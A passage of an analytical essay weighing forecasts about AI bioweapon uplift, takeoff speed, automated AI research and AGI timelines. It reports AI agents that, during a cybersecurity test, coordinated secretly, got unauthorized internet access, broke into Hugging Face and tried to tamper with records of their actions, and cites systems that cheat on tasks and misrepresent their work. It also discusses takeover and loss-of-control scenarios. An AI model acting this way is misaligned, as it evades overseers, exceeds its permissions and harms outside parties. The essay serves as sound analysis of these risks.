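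### The companies' own classifications

In July 2025, while Hong's participants were still in the laboratory, OpenAI classified its new ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological and chemical risk, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was acting as a precaution. Hong's trial does not contradict the classification, because OpenAI was responding to a danger it could not rule out, and the trial was too small to rule it out either.

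In 2026, Anthropic found that its models had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for help with novel ones. That June, its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes their testing, stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Developers classified their own models, and outsiders cannot repeat most of the tests they used. The classifications also rely largely on written tests and expert opinion. The British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise compares models with PhD-level experts on writing laboratory protocols. Hong and colleagues showed that good results of this kind can be far from success in the laboratory, at least for novices in 2025. Sacks would add that Anthropic profits from fear. But the classifications also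 have a downside for the companies, which respond to them by blocking questions that legitimate scientists want to ask. Astral Codex Ten remarks on how quickly Claude Fable "seizes up" over biology.

### Failed, borne out or not yet due

Only Amodei's forecast has clearly passed its deadline, and it was partly borne out. Within his three years, his company, Anthropic, found that its models could give significant help toward known weapons. That is less than filling in "all the missing pieces", and the trial by Hong and colleagues, the largest public one of its kind, found at most a modest benefit for novices at the start of his forecast period. His condition also makes the forecast harder to judge, because Anthropic and its main competitors did add safeguards. The absence of an attack doesn't count against him, because he never predicted one.

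Three years without a major biological attack would be weak evidence against the warnings in any case. The Global Terrorism Database records only 36 attacks with biological weapons in 50 years, and most killed nobody. With attacks this rare, three years without a major one would be unsurprising whether AI had doubled the danger or left it unchanged.

The summit chairs' statement that GPT-4 made attacks "slightly easier" described the situation at the time, and nobody has confirmed it. If stronger models helped novices too little for a trial of 153 people to detect with confidence, GPT-4 probably helped very little.

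It is too early to say that the warning about open weights has failed. Gopal and colleagues set no date, and they were writing about models more capable than Llama 2. If open models trail closed ones by six months, including in biology, then open models about as capable as those in Hong's trial were available by early 2026. The trial's results suggest that such models give novices limited help. On the same assumption, open equivalents of the models that Anthropic tested in June 2026 would follow around the end of the year, and users could remove any safeguards they had.

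## The prediction of a rapid takeoff by one dominant model

Sacks's longest attack on the doomers dealt with what a model might do for itself, while the biological warnings concerned people's use of models. He posted it on X on August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, under the heading "A best case scenario for AI?" Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces the text.

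"The Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks began. In his account, the doomers expected a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become "a godlike superintelligence". He said the opposite was happening, and gave four observations:

- The leading models had similar scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance.
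- Companies kept overtaking one another with new releases, "which shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off".
- Models were specializing in areas such as coding, math or personality, and no single one was becoming all-knowing.
- Models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function". People had to supply the context, prompt them repeatedly and check the results.

Sacks concluded that power over AI was spreading out. He wrote that five major American companies were competing at the frontier, though Lichtenberg counted eight that Sacks might have meant. Sacks also expected a large role for open models, which he said offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. He most feared an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship, and he thought having several strong companies would make that harder.

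Sacks hedged, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Near the end he repeated that nothing guaranteed the situation would last. The only cause of change he named was the end of the investment boom, which might shrink the market to a few companies. He did not discuss the possibility that self-improvement had not started yet.

### Rapid and slow takeoff before Sacks

The idea he attacked dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes the passage. Good's argument is about speed, and he did not say there would be only one such machine.

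Yudkowsky added that claim. In late 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI would at some point far surpass everything else in the world, within weeks or hours, and he thought a small team with the right insights might build it. Hanson answered that useful innovations come in many small pieces, which firms copy and trade, so one project was unlikely to outrun the rest of the world combined. But Hanson also thought change could be fast. He had argued the same year that intelligent machines could cause the world economy to double every few months or even weeks.

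The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the idea most systematically in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff was improbable. In a fast one, the first project would probably complete its takeoff before any other project began its own. This could give it what he called a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world.

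Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, disagreed in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that because many people would be trying to build powerful AI, somebody would build a slightly worse version first. He therefore expected AI to transform the economy before anyone built a superintelligence. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the current growth rate of about 3% a year, doubling takes more than 20 years, so even his slow takeoff would be the fastest economic growth in history.

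Christiano was one of the best-known researchers working on AI risk, and his position was influential among people who shared that concern.

| Forecaster | Expected speed | Leading projects | Verdict in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Hours to weeks | One | Condition never met |
| Hanson, 2008 | Economy doubling in weeks or months | Many | Condition never met |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Probably fast or moderate | One, if the takeoff is fast | Condition never met |
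| Christiano, 2018 | Years, with large economic effects before superintelligence | Many | Not yet due |

The predictions in the first three rows are conditional on a machine that can do the relevant intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as people can, and nobody has built one.

Sacks therefore described one influential school of thought fairly. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a defender of the doomers' case agreed that "rapid capability gain is a key part of the AI doom scenario". But Sacks wrote as if all doomers belonged to this school. The labels for takeoff speeds have also confused the people who use them, since a two-year takeoff is "moderate" for Bostrom and "slow" for most others. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, lists takeoff speeds among the concepts he wishes people in AI safety would rely on less.

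Four months before Sacks's post, Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027*. In it, a rapid takeoff begins in 2027, and until then the leading company's rivals are only three to nine months behind. The best-known version of the prediction with specific dates therefore included a close race in 2025.

### How much leapfrogging proves

Sacks was right that no such takeoff was under way when he wrote in August 2025. If one system had been improving itself faster and faster, its lead would have grown and no rival could have overtaken it, but rivals did overtake one another. To show that the prediction was wrong, Sacks also needed to show that the takeoff should have started by then. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had set no date, and they expected the sudden change only once AI became good enough at improving AI.

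In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor. An hour before the pile in Chicago became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining and produced very little power. An observer looking only at the output would have seen no sign of what came next. The analogy explains how a sudden change can follow a quiet period, but it doesn't show that AI research has a similar threshold.

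The close race counts against some versions of the prediction. Yudkowsky's 2008 picture, in which a small team pulls ahead through superior insight, has held up badly. Progress since then has come from several rich companies doing very large training runs with similar methods. Someone who held the 2008 view should have been surprised, and should now think it less likely that an unknown project will overtake the whole industry.

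Whether a later takeoff would have a single winner depends on the leader's head start and on how long the takeoff lasts. If the second company is two months behind and the takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader finishes before its rival begins. If the takeoff lasts three years, the two companies go through most of it together. Parity at the start therefore makes domination by one company less likely in a takeoff lasting years, but does little to prevent it in one lasting days.

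Even in a longer takeoff, a short lead can become a large gap in ability. If AI research became ten times as fast as it is today, a company two months ahead would be ahead by 20 months of progress at today's pace. Its rival would also speed up, but two months later. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) warns that modest leads could turn into "decisive ones".

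Leapfrogging is very weak evidence about whether a rapid takeoff will happen, because both people who expect one and people who don't would have predicted competition. The two sides did once make different predictions about the same event. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano, who expected smoother progress, gave about 8%. Several developers reached it in the summer of 2025, as Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* recounts. This was only weeks before Sacks's post. Neither man had expected the result, but it slightly favors Yudkowsky, who had thought it twice as likely.

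### Cowen's endorsement and Mowshowitz's reply

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, reprinted the post on his blog under the headline "David Sacks is correct". He wrote that he was pleased with GPT-5 but saw it as evidence against the more extreme scenarios, "whether destructive or utopian". He called the replies to Sacks on X "rather unconvincing" without saying why.

Cowen's claim is more careful than his headline. A new model that improves on its predecessors by an ordinary amount is some evidence against both extremes, because an explosive takeoff would at some point require an extraordinary improvement. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely such a jump was that summer, and few forecasters had expected one so early.

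Mowshowitz replied later that month in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025). He thought GPT-5's launch and disappointing reception had given Washington a false impression that AI had stalled. He accused Sacks of repeating what Sacks had said since joining the administration. He argued that the government had already decided to treat AI as a contest for market share and had made its chip deal with the United Arab Emirates months earlier, so GPT-5 could not have been the reason for either. He thought progress might stall before AGI, but called it "crazy" to claim to know that it would.

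That argument is mostly about motive and timing, and it does not refute Sacks's four observations. Mowshowitz largely agreed with Sacks about the competition itself. He saw three leading laboratories, each with its own strengths, and admitted that the race was closer than one would have expected.

Mowshowitz's most damaging point is that outsiders might not see one company pulling ahead. A company that built an exceptional model for coding and research would have good reasons to delay releasing it, because competitors could use the model in their own work or train their systems on its output. Released products would then continue to leapfrog one another while that company moved ahead in private. He offered no evidence that this had happened, but a takeoff driven by AI research would start inside a company and show up last in public benchmarks.

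Two months after Sacks's post, Clark argued the opposite in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He compared society to a child who turns on the light and finds that the creatures in the room are real. He complained that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI was not about to go into a "hard takeoff" (a rapid one). He treated a hard takeoff as a serious possibility but gave no date. Sacks responded the next day with his accusation of fear-mongering.

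### The four observations, a year later

Leapfrogging continued for at least ten months after Sacks wrote. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, and it found that the lead on this index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. This also supports Sacks's claim that the leading models cluster together, since the lead could hardly change so often if one company were far in front. However, the index covers only models that outsiders can test, so it can't be used to check Mowshowitz's point about private ones.

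The claim about specialization was the weakest of the four from the start. Models do differ in their strengths, but a takeoff requires a system that is very good at AI research, not an all-knowing one. AI research consists largely of coding and mathematics, the two skills Sacks named as examples of specialization. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) separates "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output, and its model shows that narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones. In that case, AI could improve very quickly at research while most users and businesses noticed little change.

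The remark about objectives is now the least accurate, though it is still true in the narrow sense that people choose the objective function, the measure a system is trained to maximize. People also still have to check the results. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. But the systems need much less step-by-step guidance than Sacks described. The best now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks that took seconds in 2023.

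Choosing a system's goal also turned out to be different from controlling how it pursues that goal. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Although OpenAI had set the task, the agents used methods that nobody had authorized, which is enough to undermine the reassurance Sacks drew from his observation.

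### AI doing AI research

A takeoff depends on how much of AI research AI can do. The most direct published measure is Anthropic's estimate of the share of its own research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and no outsider has confirmed them.

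Anthropic also looked for an effect on the speed of progress and found no sustained doubling. The two findings are compatible because, if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole project would go only about 1.35 times as fast. On the same assumptions, AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace. Writing code is evidently not the main constraint on progress. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, but progress did not speed up nearly that much.

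Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration. They use the term for progress that keeps speeding up without any added researchers or computing power from outside. The loop they study has three links. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same computing power, more capable models make research more productive, and more productive research yields better algorithms. The strength of the whole loop is the product of three quantities:

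- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The researchers assume that each triples every year, which gives a return of 1.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, measured on Epoch's index. In practice, tripling efficiency adds about seven points.
- The response of research to capability is the least certain. From productivity gains that AI engineers report, the researchers estimate that each extra point on the index has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

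Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. With the first two values fixed, the third would have to be at least 15%. At 9%, the product is about 0.6, so each improvement leads to another about 60% as large, and the effect fades unless people add more researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI is not in a self-sustaining acceleration. They also find that the response of research to capability has been rising recently, so a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future is still possible under their model.

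The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in the two figures. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, but the earlier estimates the researchers collected run up to tenfold. A tenfold rate would lower the threshold to about 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough at 9%. An estimate of 2.5-fold a year for the largest models would raise the threshold to about 18%. The 9% rests on engineers' own reports, which vary widely. Technical workers in one survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was about four times.

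Crossing the threshold might not bring the explosion that Good thought certain. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part slows progress. Some improvements also have a limit. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast.

Chan and colleagues considered what would happen after AI had taken over all of the research. They come from universities, research institutes and companies, and include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared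 with the thousands of people such companies employ now.

Whether that workforce would produce an explosion depends partly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists summarize this in a number called *r*. After full automation, progress slows if *r* is below 1 and speeds up if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from historical data on three areas of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of today's progress would take five weeks.

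Limited computing power or slow training could well prevent an explosion. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and if those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes like training would matter. They judge that productivity gains from automation have not reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are "likely approaching" it.

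That judgment should not count as independent confirmation of Cunningham's result, because Chan and colleagues cite an earlier version of the same study for it. Several signatories also work for companies that are trying to automate AI research and that benefit if investors believe it will succeed. But the signatories also call for outside auditors and possible limits on the pace of development, which makes it less likely that they are trying to promote their employers' work.

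The evidence of 2026 therefore supports Sacks more strongly about the past than about the future. No rapid takeoff had begun when he wrote, and as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, none has begun since. But the process expected to start one, which his post did not mention, grew in five months from a minor part of one company's research to about a quarter of it.

### Catastrophe without a dominant model

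If Sacks is right that no single system will ever pull away from the others, that removes one route to catastrophe, in which a lone superintelligence, or whoever controls it, faces no rival strong enough to resist. Chan and colleagues also take this danger seriously. They warn that AI could erode the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another, a concern that overlaps with Sacks's fear of an alliance between corporate and state power. They agree with him that spreading capabilities widely could help preserve those checks.

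Other dangers don't depend on one model being dominant. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if five others can too. With more such models, an attacker has more places to look for weak safeguards, and the open models that Sacks welcomes let users remove the safeguards. Rivals with equally good AI could work on defenses, but in biology these may come too slowly. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

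Competition can also make each developer less careful. A company that believes its rivals are seven weeks behind has a reason to skip a two-month safety test, even if all of them would prefer that everyone ran it. Sacks thought vigorous competition "brings out the best in everyone". It probably does for price and quality, which customers notice immediately, but they may not notice that a company has neglected a rare and severe risk until it causes harm. Near-equality between countries can also be unstable. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might threaten or attack a rival to stop it from gaining a decisive lead, which could cause a war even if no state ever gained such a lead.

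People could also lose control gradually. Christiano, who expected a slow takeoff, described this in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Companies and governments would hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable targets, such as profit or reported crime, and people would gradually lose the ability to get what they actually care about. No system would need to seize power, and each step would look sensible to the organization that took it. In the essay's second scenario, many systems that had learned to seek influence would fail together during a crisis such as a war or a natural disaster. Bostrom also devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* to worlds with many competing AIs, and did not find them safe. These arguments describe what could happen, and no one has a good way to estimate how likely it is.

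Sacks answered by quoting the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" instead of a single AGI that would "turn us all into paperclips". This balance protects people only if each AI reliably acts for the humans on its side. The Hugging Face incident gives some reason to doubt this, because hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately cooperated against their operator's restrictions. The incident shows that multiple AI systems will not necessarily check one another, but because the agents all belonged to one company, it does not show that rival companies' systems would join forces.

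## Forecasts that AGI was imminent

In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks's White House colleague Sriram Krishnan wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". His claim was about when AGI would arrive, while Sacks's post that month was about how a takeoff would unfold. Krishnan's statement and Sacks's "Doomer narratives were wrong" are the plainest official claims that a forecast about AI had failed.

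Whether Krishnan was right depends on what he meant by "imminent", which he didn't define. Mowshowitz thought the claim reasonable if the word meant within six months or perhaps a year, because GPT-5 gave outsiders some idea of what OpenAI had in preparation. The claim does not follow if the word meant within several years, which is the period that matters when a government writes laws or decides which chips to export. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, and another gap of that length would end in January 2028, a year before Trump's term does. Hardly anyone had put their median date for AGI in 2025, so its failure to arrive by that August refuted very few forecasts.

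### Did Krishnan repeat the claim in 2026?

The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House* reported in June 2026 that Krishnan would leave at the end of the month to start an outside institution for influencing technology policy. On July 3 the *Financial Times* published an interview with him about the case against regulation, but that subject alone doesn't establish that he repeated his claim about AGI there.

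The published accounts of the interview give no sign that Krishnan said forecasts of imminent AGI had been "proven wrong". PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* quotes him promising that "there will not be an FDA for AI" and objecting to any system in which a company needs "a team of lawyers" to release a model. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* (2026), he also thought the companies had spent too much time on worst cases such as mass job losses and existential risk, and too little on what AI could do for healthcare and productivity. Neither account contains a statement about AGI. On the legal podcast *Law, disrupted* on July 28, Krishnan said his point in the interview had been about bureaucracy. The phrase "proven wrong" dates from August 2025, so a summary that places it in the interview merges two statements made eleven months apart.

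On the podcast, he said "we are riding this exponent", expected models to keep improving faster, and called the next 18 months to two years critical. He described the attack on Hugging Face as maybe one of the first times a model escaped containment, something "people have long talked about". He did not withdraw his earlier claim, and expecting rapid progress is consistent with thinking AGI is distant. But anyone who cites his 2025 remarks as proof that the government considers AGI remote should also include what he said in 2026.

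### How GPT-5 came to look like a wall

OpenAI had raised expectations itself. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and that by August he was saying the term was not useful. He had also said that GPT-5 scared him. When it launched, users met technical bugs and found that OpenAI had removed the older models without warning. In the *New Yorker* article *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport quoted Gary Marcus, who called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". The *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall".

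Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argues that these articles made the wrong comparison. GPT-5 looked like a small step because reviewers in 2025 compared it with competitors that were a few months old, while reviewers in 2023 had compared GPT-4 with models that were a year or more old. GPT-5 was a large improvement over GPT-4, scoring 69 out of 100 on a composite of leading benchmarks where GPT-4 scored 25, and the price of processing a million tokens had fallen from $37.50 to $3.44.

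Some benchmarks had too little room left to show another big leap. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, a gain of 42 points. Later models could improve on GPT-4's score by at most 14 points. Researchers call this saturation, and it makes steady progress look like a plateau.

METR, an organization that tests AI models, uses a measure with no fixed ceiling. It times skilled people on programming tasks and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. In the figures Obsolete gives, that length was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was slightly smaller than the one before it, about 27-fold compared with 33-fold, but it took five months less. Models kept improving on this measure after the summer of 2025, and by May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude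 Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the point beyond which it considers its own tasks unreliable.

The critics had a better point about method. Newport traced the leaps of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. GPT-5 was not a leap of that kind. But as Mowshowitz pointed out in *GPT-5*, people judged the model as if OpenAI had greatly scaled up the computing power behind it. OpenAI had not done so, and had designed it to serve hundreds of millions of users cheaply. Its modest gains were therefore weak evidence of what a much larger model could do.

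A shortened quotation also made the claim that AI had hit a wall seem stronger. The *Financial Times* quoted Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher, as saying that it made sense to focus more on applications than on "abstract ideas like AGI". It left out his next sentence, in which he said that the technology was still advancing very rapidly and that existing systems were very limited compared with what was coming. The newspaper restored the sentence after he complained on X.

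Rohit Krishnan, the investor who had mocked proposals to cap model size (not the White House adviser), welcomed the change of mood but did not conclude that AGI was far off. In Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, he described a "collective waking up amongst the AI doomers", yet he thought GPT-5 was amazing and wrote that AGI was "in the offing". He argued for calm because companies adopt new technology slowly, whatever the models can do.

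### Amodei's 90%

The clearest miss among the optimistic forecasts came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and nearly all of it within twelve. Because he named an event and a deadline, his forecast is a much better test than most of the statements that people call failed.

The forecast had failed by its first deadline, September 2025. Mowshowitz estimated then that AI wrote about 40% of all code generated and 20–25% of the code that went into production. These estimates are rough because nobody counts all the world's code, but even double the production share would have been at most half.

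Amodei had not said whose code he meant. If he meant code at companies like his own, his forecast was closer, but still early. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software that May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own, and the company makes the tool and has every reason to use it. May 2026 was also two months after the date by which Amodei had expected AI to write nearly all code. A forecast in March 2025 that AI would remain a kind of autocomplete would have been further off.

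Mowshowitz had said at the time that he would bet against the forecast. Looking back, he thought Amodei's main mistake was misjudging how fast programmers and companies would adopt the tools, though he also thought the models of early 2025 were not ready. If the models lacked the ability, AGI is probably further away than Amodei thought, but if people were merely slow to use them, the failed forecast is better evidence about workplace adoption than about AI capability.

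The share of code written by AI is a weak measure of progress in any case. Obsolete mentions two 2025 experiments by METR. In one, AI tools seem to have slowed programmers down, though the programmers thought they were working faster. In the other, code that passed automated tests still needed a lot of work before anyone could use it. Such code counts toward AI's 90% even if repairing it takes as much time as AI saved.

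Anthropic has made a larger forecast, which has not yet come due but soon will. On August 31, 2025, Jack Clark said that things were "pretty well on track" for developers to be able to build what Anthropic calls powerful AI by the end of 2026, with many copies running in 2027. Amodei had defined powerful AI in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields. Clark acknowledged many reasons it might not happen.

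### AI 2027 and its postponement

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Larsen, Kokotajlo and colleagues, reached Washington more directly than any other forecast of imminent AGI. Vice President Vance mentioned it by name. In the scenario, a fictional American company's AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027. The company uses it to speed up its research, and superintelligence follows within about a year. In one ending, the race continues and the AI kills nearly everyone; in the other, the developers slow down in time and people keep control.

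Later in 2025 Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and that his estimate for AGI was now "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. Marcus announced this as breaking news in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, and wrote that Krishnan was furious at having been "sold a bill of goods". He described the scenario as one in which AGI arrives in 2027 "and in short order kills us all", which leaves out its second ending. Marcus also wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not come this decade, but "around 2030" is a weaker claim, since it leaves something like an even chance of AGI by about then.

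The postponement was also smaller than it looked. AI 2027 took its title from the year in which AGI arrives in one scenario, and its authors had never expected AGI that year with any confidence. At publication, Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, was 2028, and that of his co-author Eli Lifland was in the early 2030s.

The two can differ even when the forecaster considers the story's year the most likely one. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, then 14% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the rest spread over later decades or never. 2027 is the most likely single year, but the chances add up to only 19% by the end of that year and don't pass 50% until 2030. Forecasts of AGI tend to have this lopsided shape because it cannot arrive much sooner than now but could arrive much later.

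A detailed scenario is less likely still. If a story depends on ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. Marcus made this point when *AI 2027* appeared, calling it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and writing that there was a very small probability of the future going exactly that way. He was right, though the same is true of any equally detailed story in which AI disappoints. A title without a year in it would have avoided some confusion, since an official who had read only the title could reasonably feel misled by the revision.

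The authors have since compared their story with events. They judged that AI had progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. This was a self-assessment, but they had published enough numbers in advance for others to check it. In the scenario, the superhuman programmer arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 35 months and arrive in March 2028. At 75%, it would take about 31 months and arrive in autumn 2027. These estimates assume a constant pace, but the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up research, so small early delays could grow or shrink.

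In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their dates forward again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimated that METR's measure of task length was doubling every four to four and a half months, compared with an average of about seven months since 2019.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, by its authors' own grading. Its forecasts for 2027 are still pending, as is Marcus's reply that AGI will not arrive during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

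### Experts who expected too little

People who collect failed predictions about AI rarely include the ones that were too cautious. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 published AI scientists when machines would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high school history essay. She put the same questions to a new group in the summer of 2022. Alexander graded both surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not neutral about whether experts are too cautious, but he published the full list of milestones with his grades.

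The first group did well, placing six milestones too early and six too late, and correctly dating the history essay to 2023. The second group, surveyed in 2022, did badly. Nine milestones were reached earlier than they expected and none later, and for eight of those nine they had given less than a 10% chance of it happening so soon. Some of their forecasts were already wrong when they made them. They expected a program to beat champion poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones three months after the survey closed, though the experts had expected these to take between four and ten years.

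Alexander suspected that many respondents had no real model of progress and were giving whatever delay sounded sensible for a hard problem. The typical predicted date slipped by three years between the two surveys, which were six years apart. The wording of the question also made a large difference. In the 2016 survey, Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked when machines could do so for every occupation, the median was 2138.

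More recent panels have made the same kind of mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys both AI experts and forecasters with strong track records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Skeptics who predicted that progress would halt have done no better. Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022, before ChatGPT. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a skeptical forecast with a specific date. It partly cited AI's poor scores on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, sets of puzzles that people find easy. The best models now score about 98% on ARC-AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months. The forecast can't be graded until 2030, and it may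 still be right even though one of its reasons no longer holds.

People who don't fear AI have also made bold forecasts. Jason Calacanis, who hosts *All-In* with Sacks, said in 2025 that Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers with robots before 2030. That would need something close to AGI and a great many robots. When someone offered to bet against him, he made a much safer prediction, writing that this would not be a controversial view in 2035 and that in 2030 "we will be deep in that transition".

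### The case for a late date

The best argument for patience is that an impressive demonstration can be far from a system that people can rely on. In his essay on doomers, Marcus pointed out that self-driving cars could get around Menlo Park, California, in mild weather a decade ago but had still not driven through a winter in Buffalo. He wrote that language models in mid-2025 made up facts, broke the rules of chess, and had no stable picture of the world, and he found it unbelievable that developers would solve all of these problems within two to three years. Some of his assessment is out of date. He could find hardly any field in which the models worked without human intervention, but agents now carry out programming tasks that last for hours. Still, he argued that AGI requires solving every one of the problems, and nobody has shown that they are all solved.

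Marcus expects AGI sooner than his headlines suggest. In September 2025 he estimated that it was 8 to 15 years away and called 2029 "awfully unlikely". The table compares his estimate with other forecasts, including those from Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make predictions and are scored on them.

| Forecaster | Made in | What has to arrive | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | August 2025 | A system smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields | End of 2026 |
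| Metaculus, easier question | July 2026 | A system that can pass the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Late 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 (since moved earlier) |
| Metaculus, harder question | July 2026 | A system that can answer expert questions, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set | October 2032 |
| Marcus | September 2025 | AI "as smart and as flexible as any human expert" | 2033 to 2040 |
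| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 |

Much of the spread in dates comes from differences in what each forecast counted as AGI, shown in the third column. A system could pass the easier Metaculus test years before it could outperform nine in ten lawyers, accountants and architects. The institute's experts gave the latest date partly because they were asked about the most demanding test.

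The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave a median probability of 80%. Together, these imply a chance of roughly 40% that AGI arrives by 2050. The figure is only approximate because the two medians come from separate questions. The date by which the experts consider AGI as likely as not must therefore be later than 2050. Still, a 40% chance within 24 years of machines that outperform most professionals at nearly all desk work is substantial. The same institute thinks these experts' forecasts of progress on benchmarks have been too slow, but they could still be right about occupations, which are harder to master than benchmarks.

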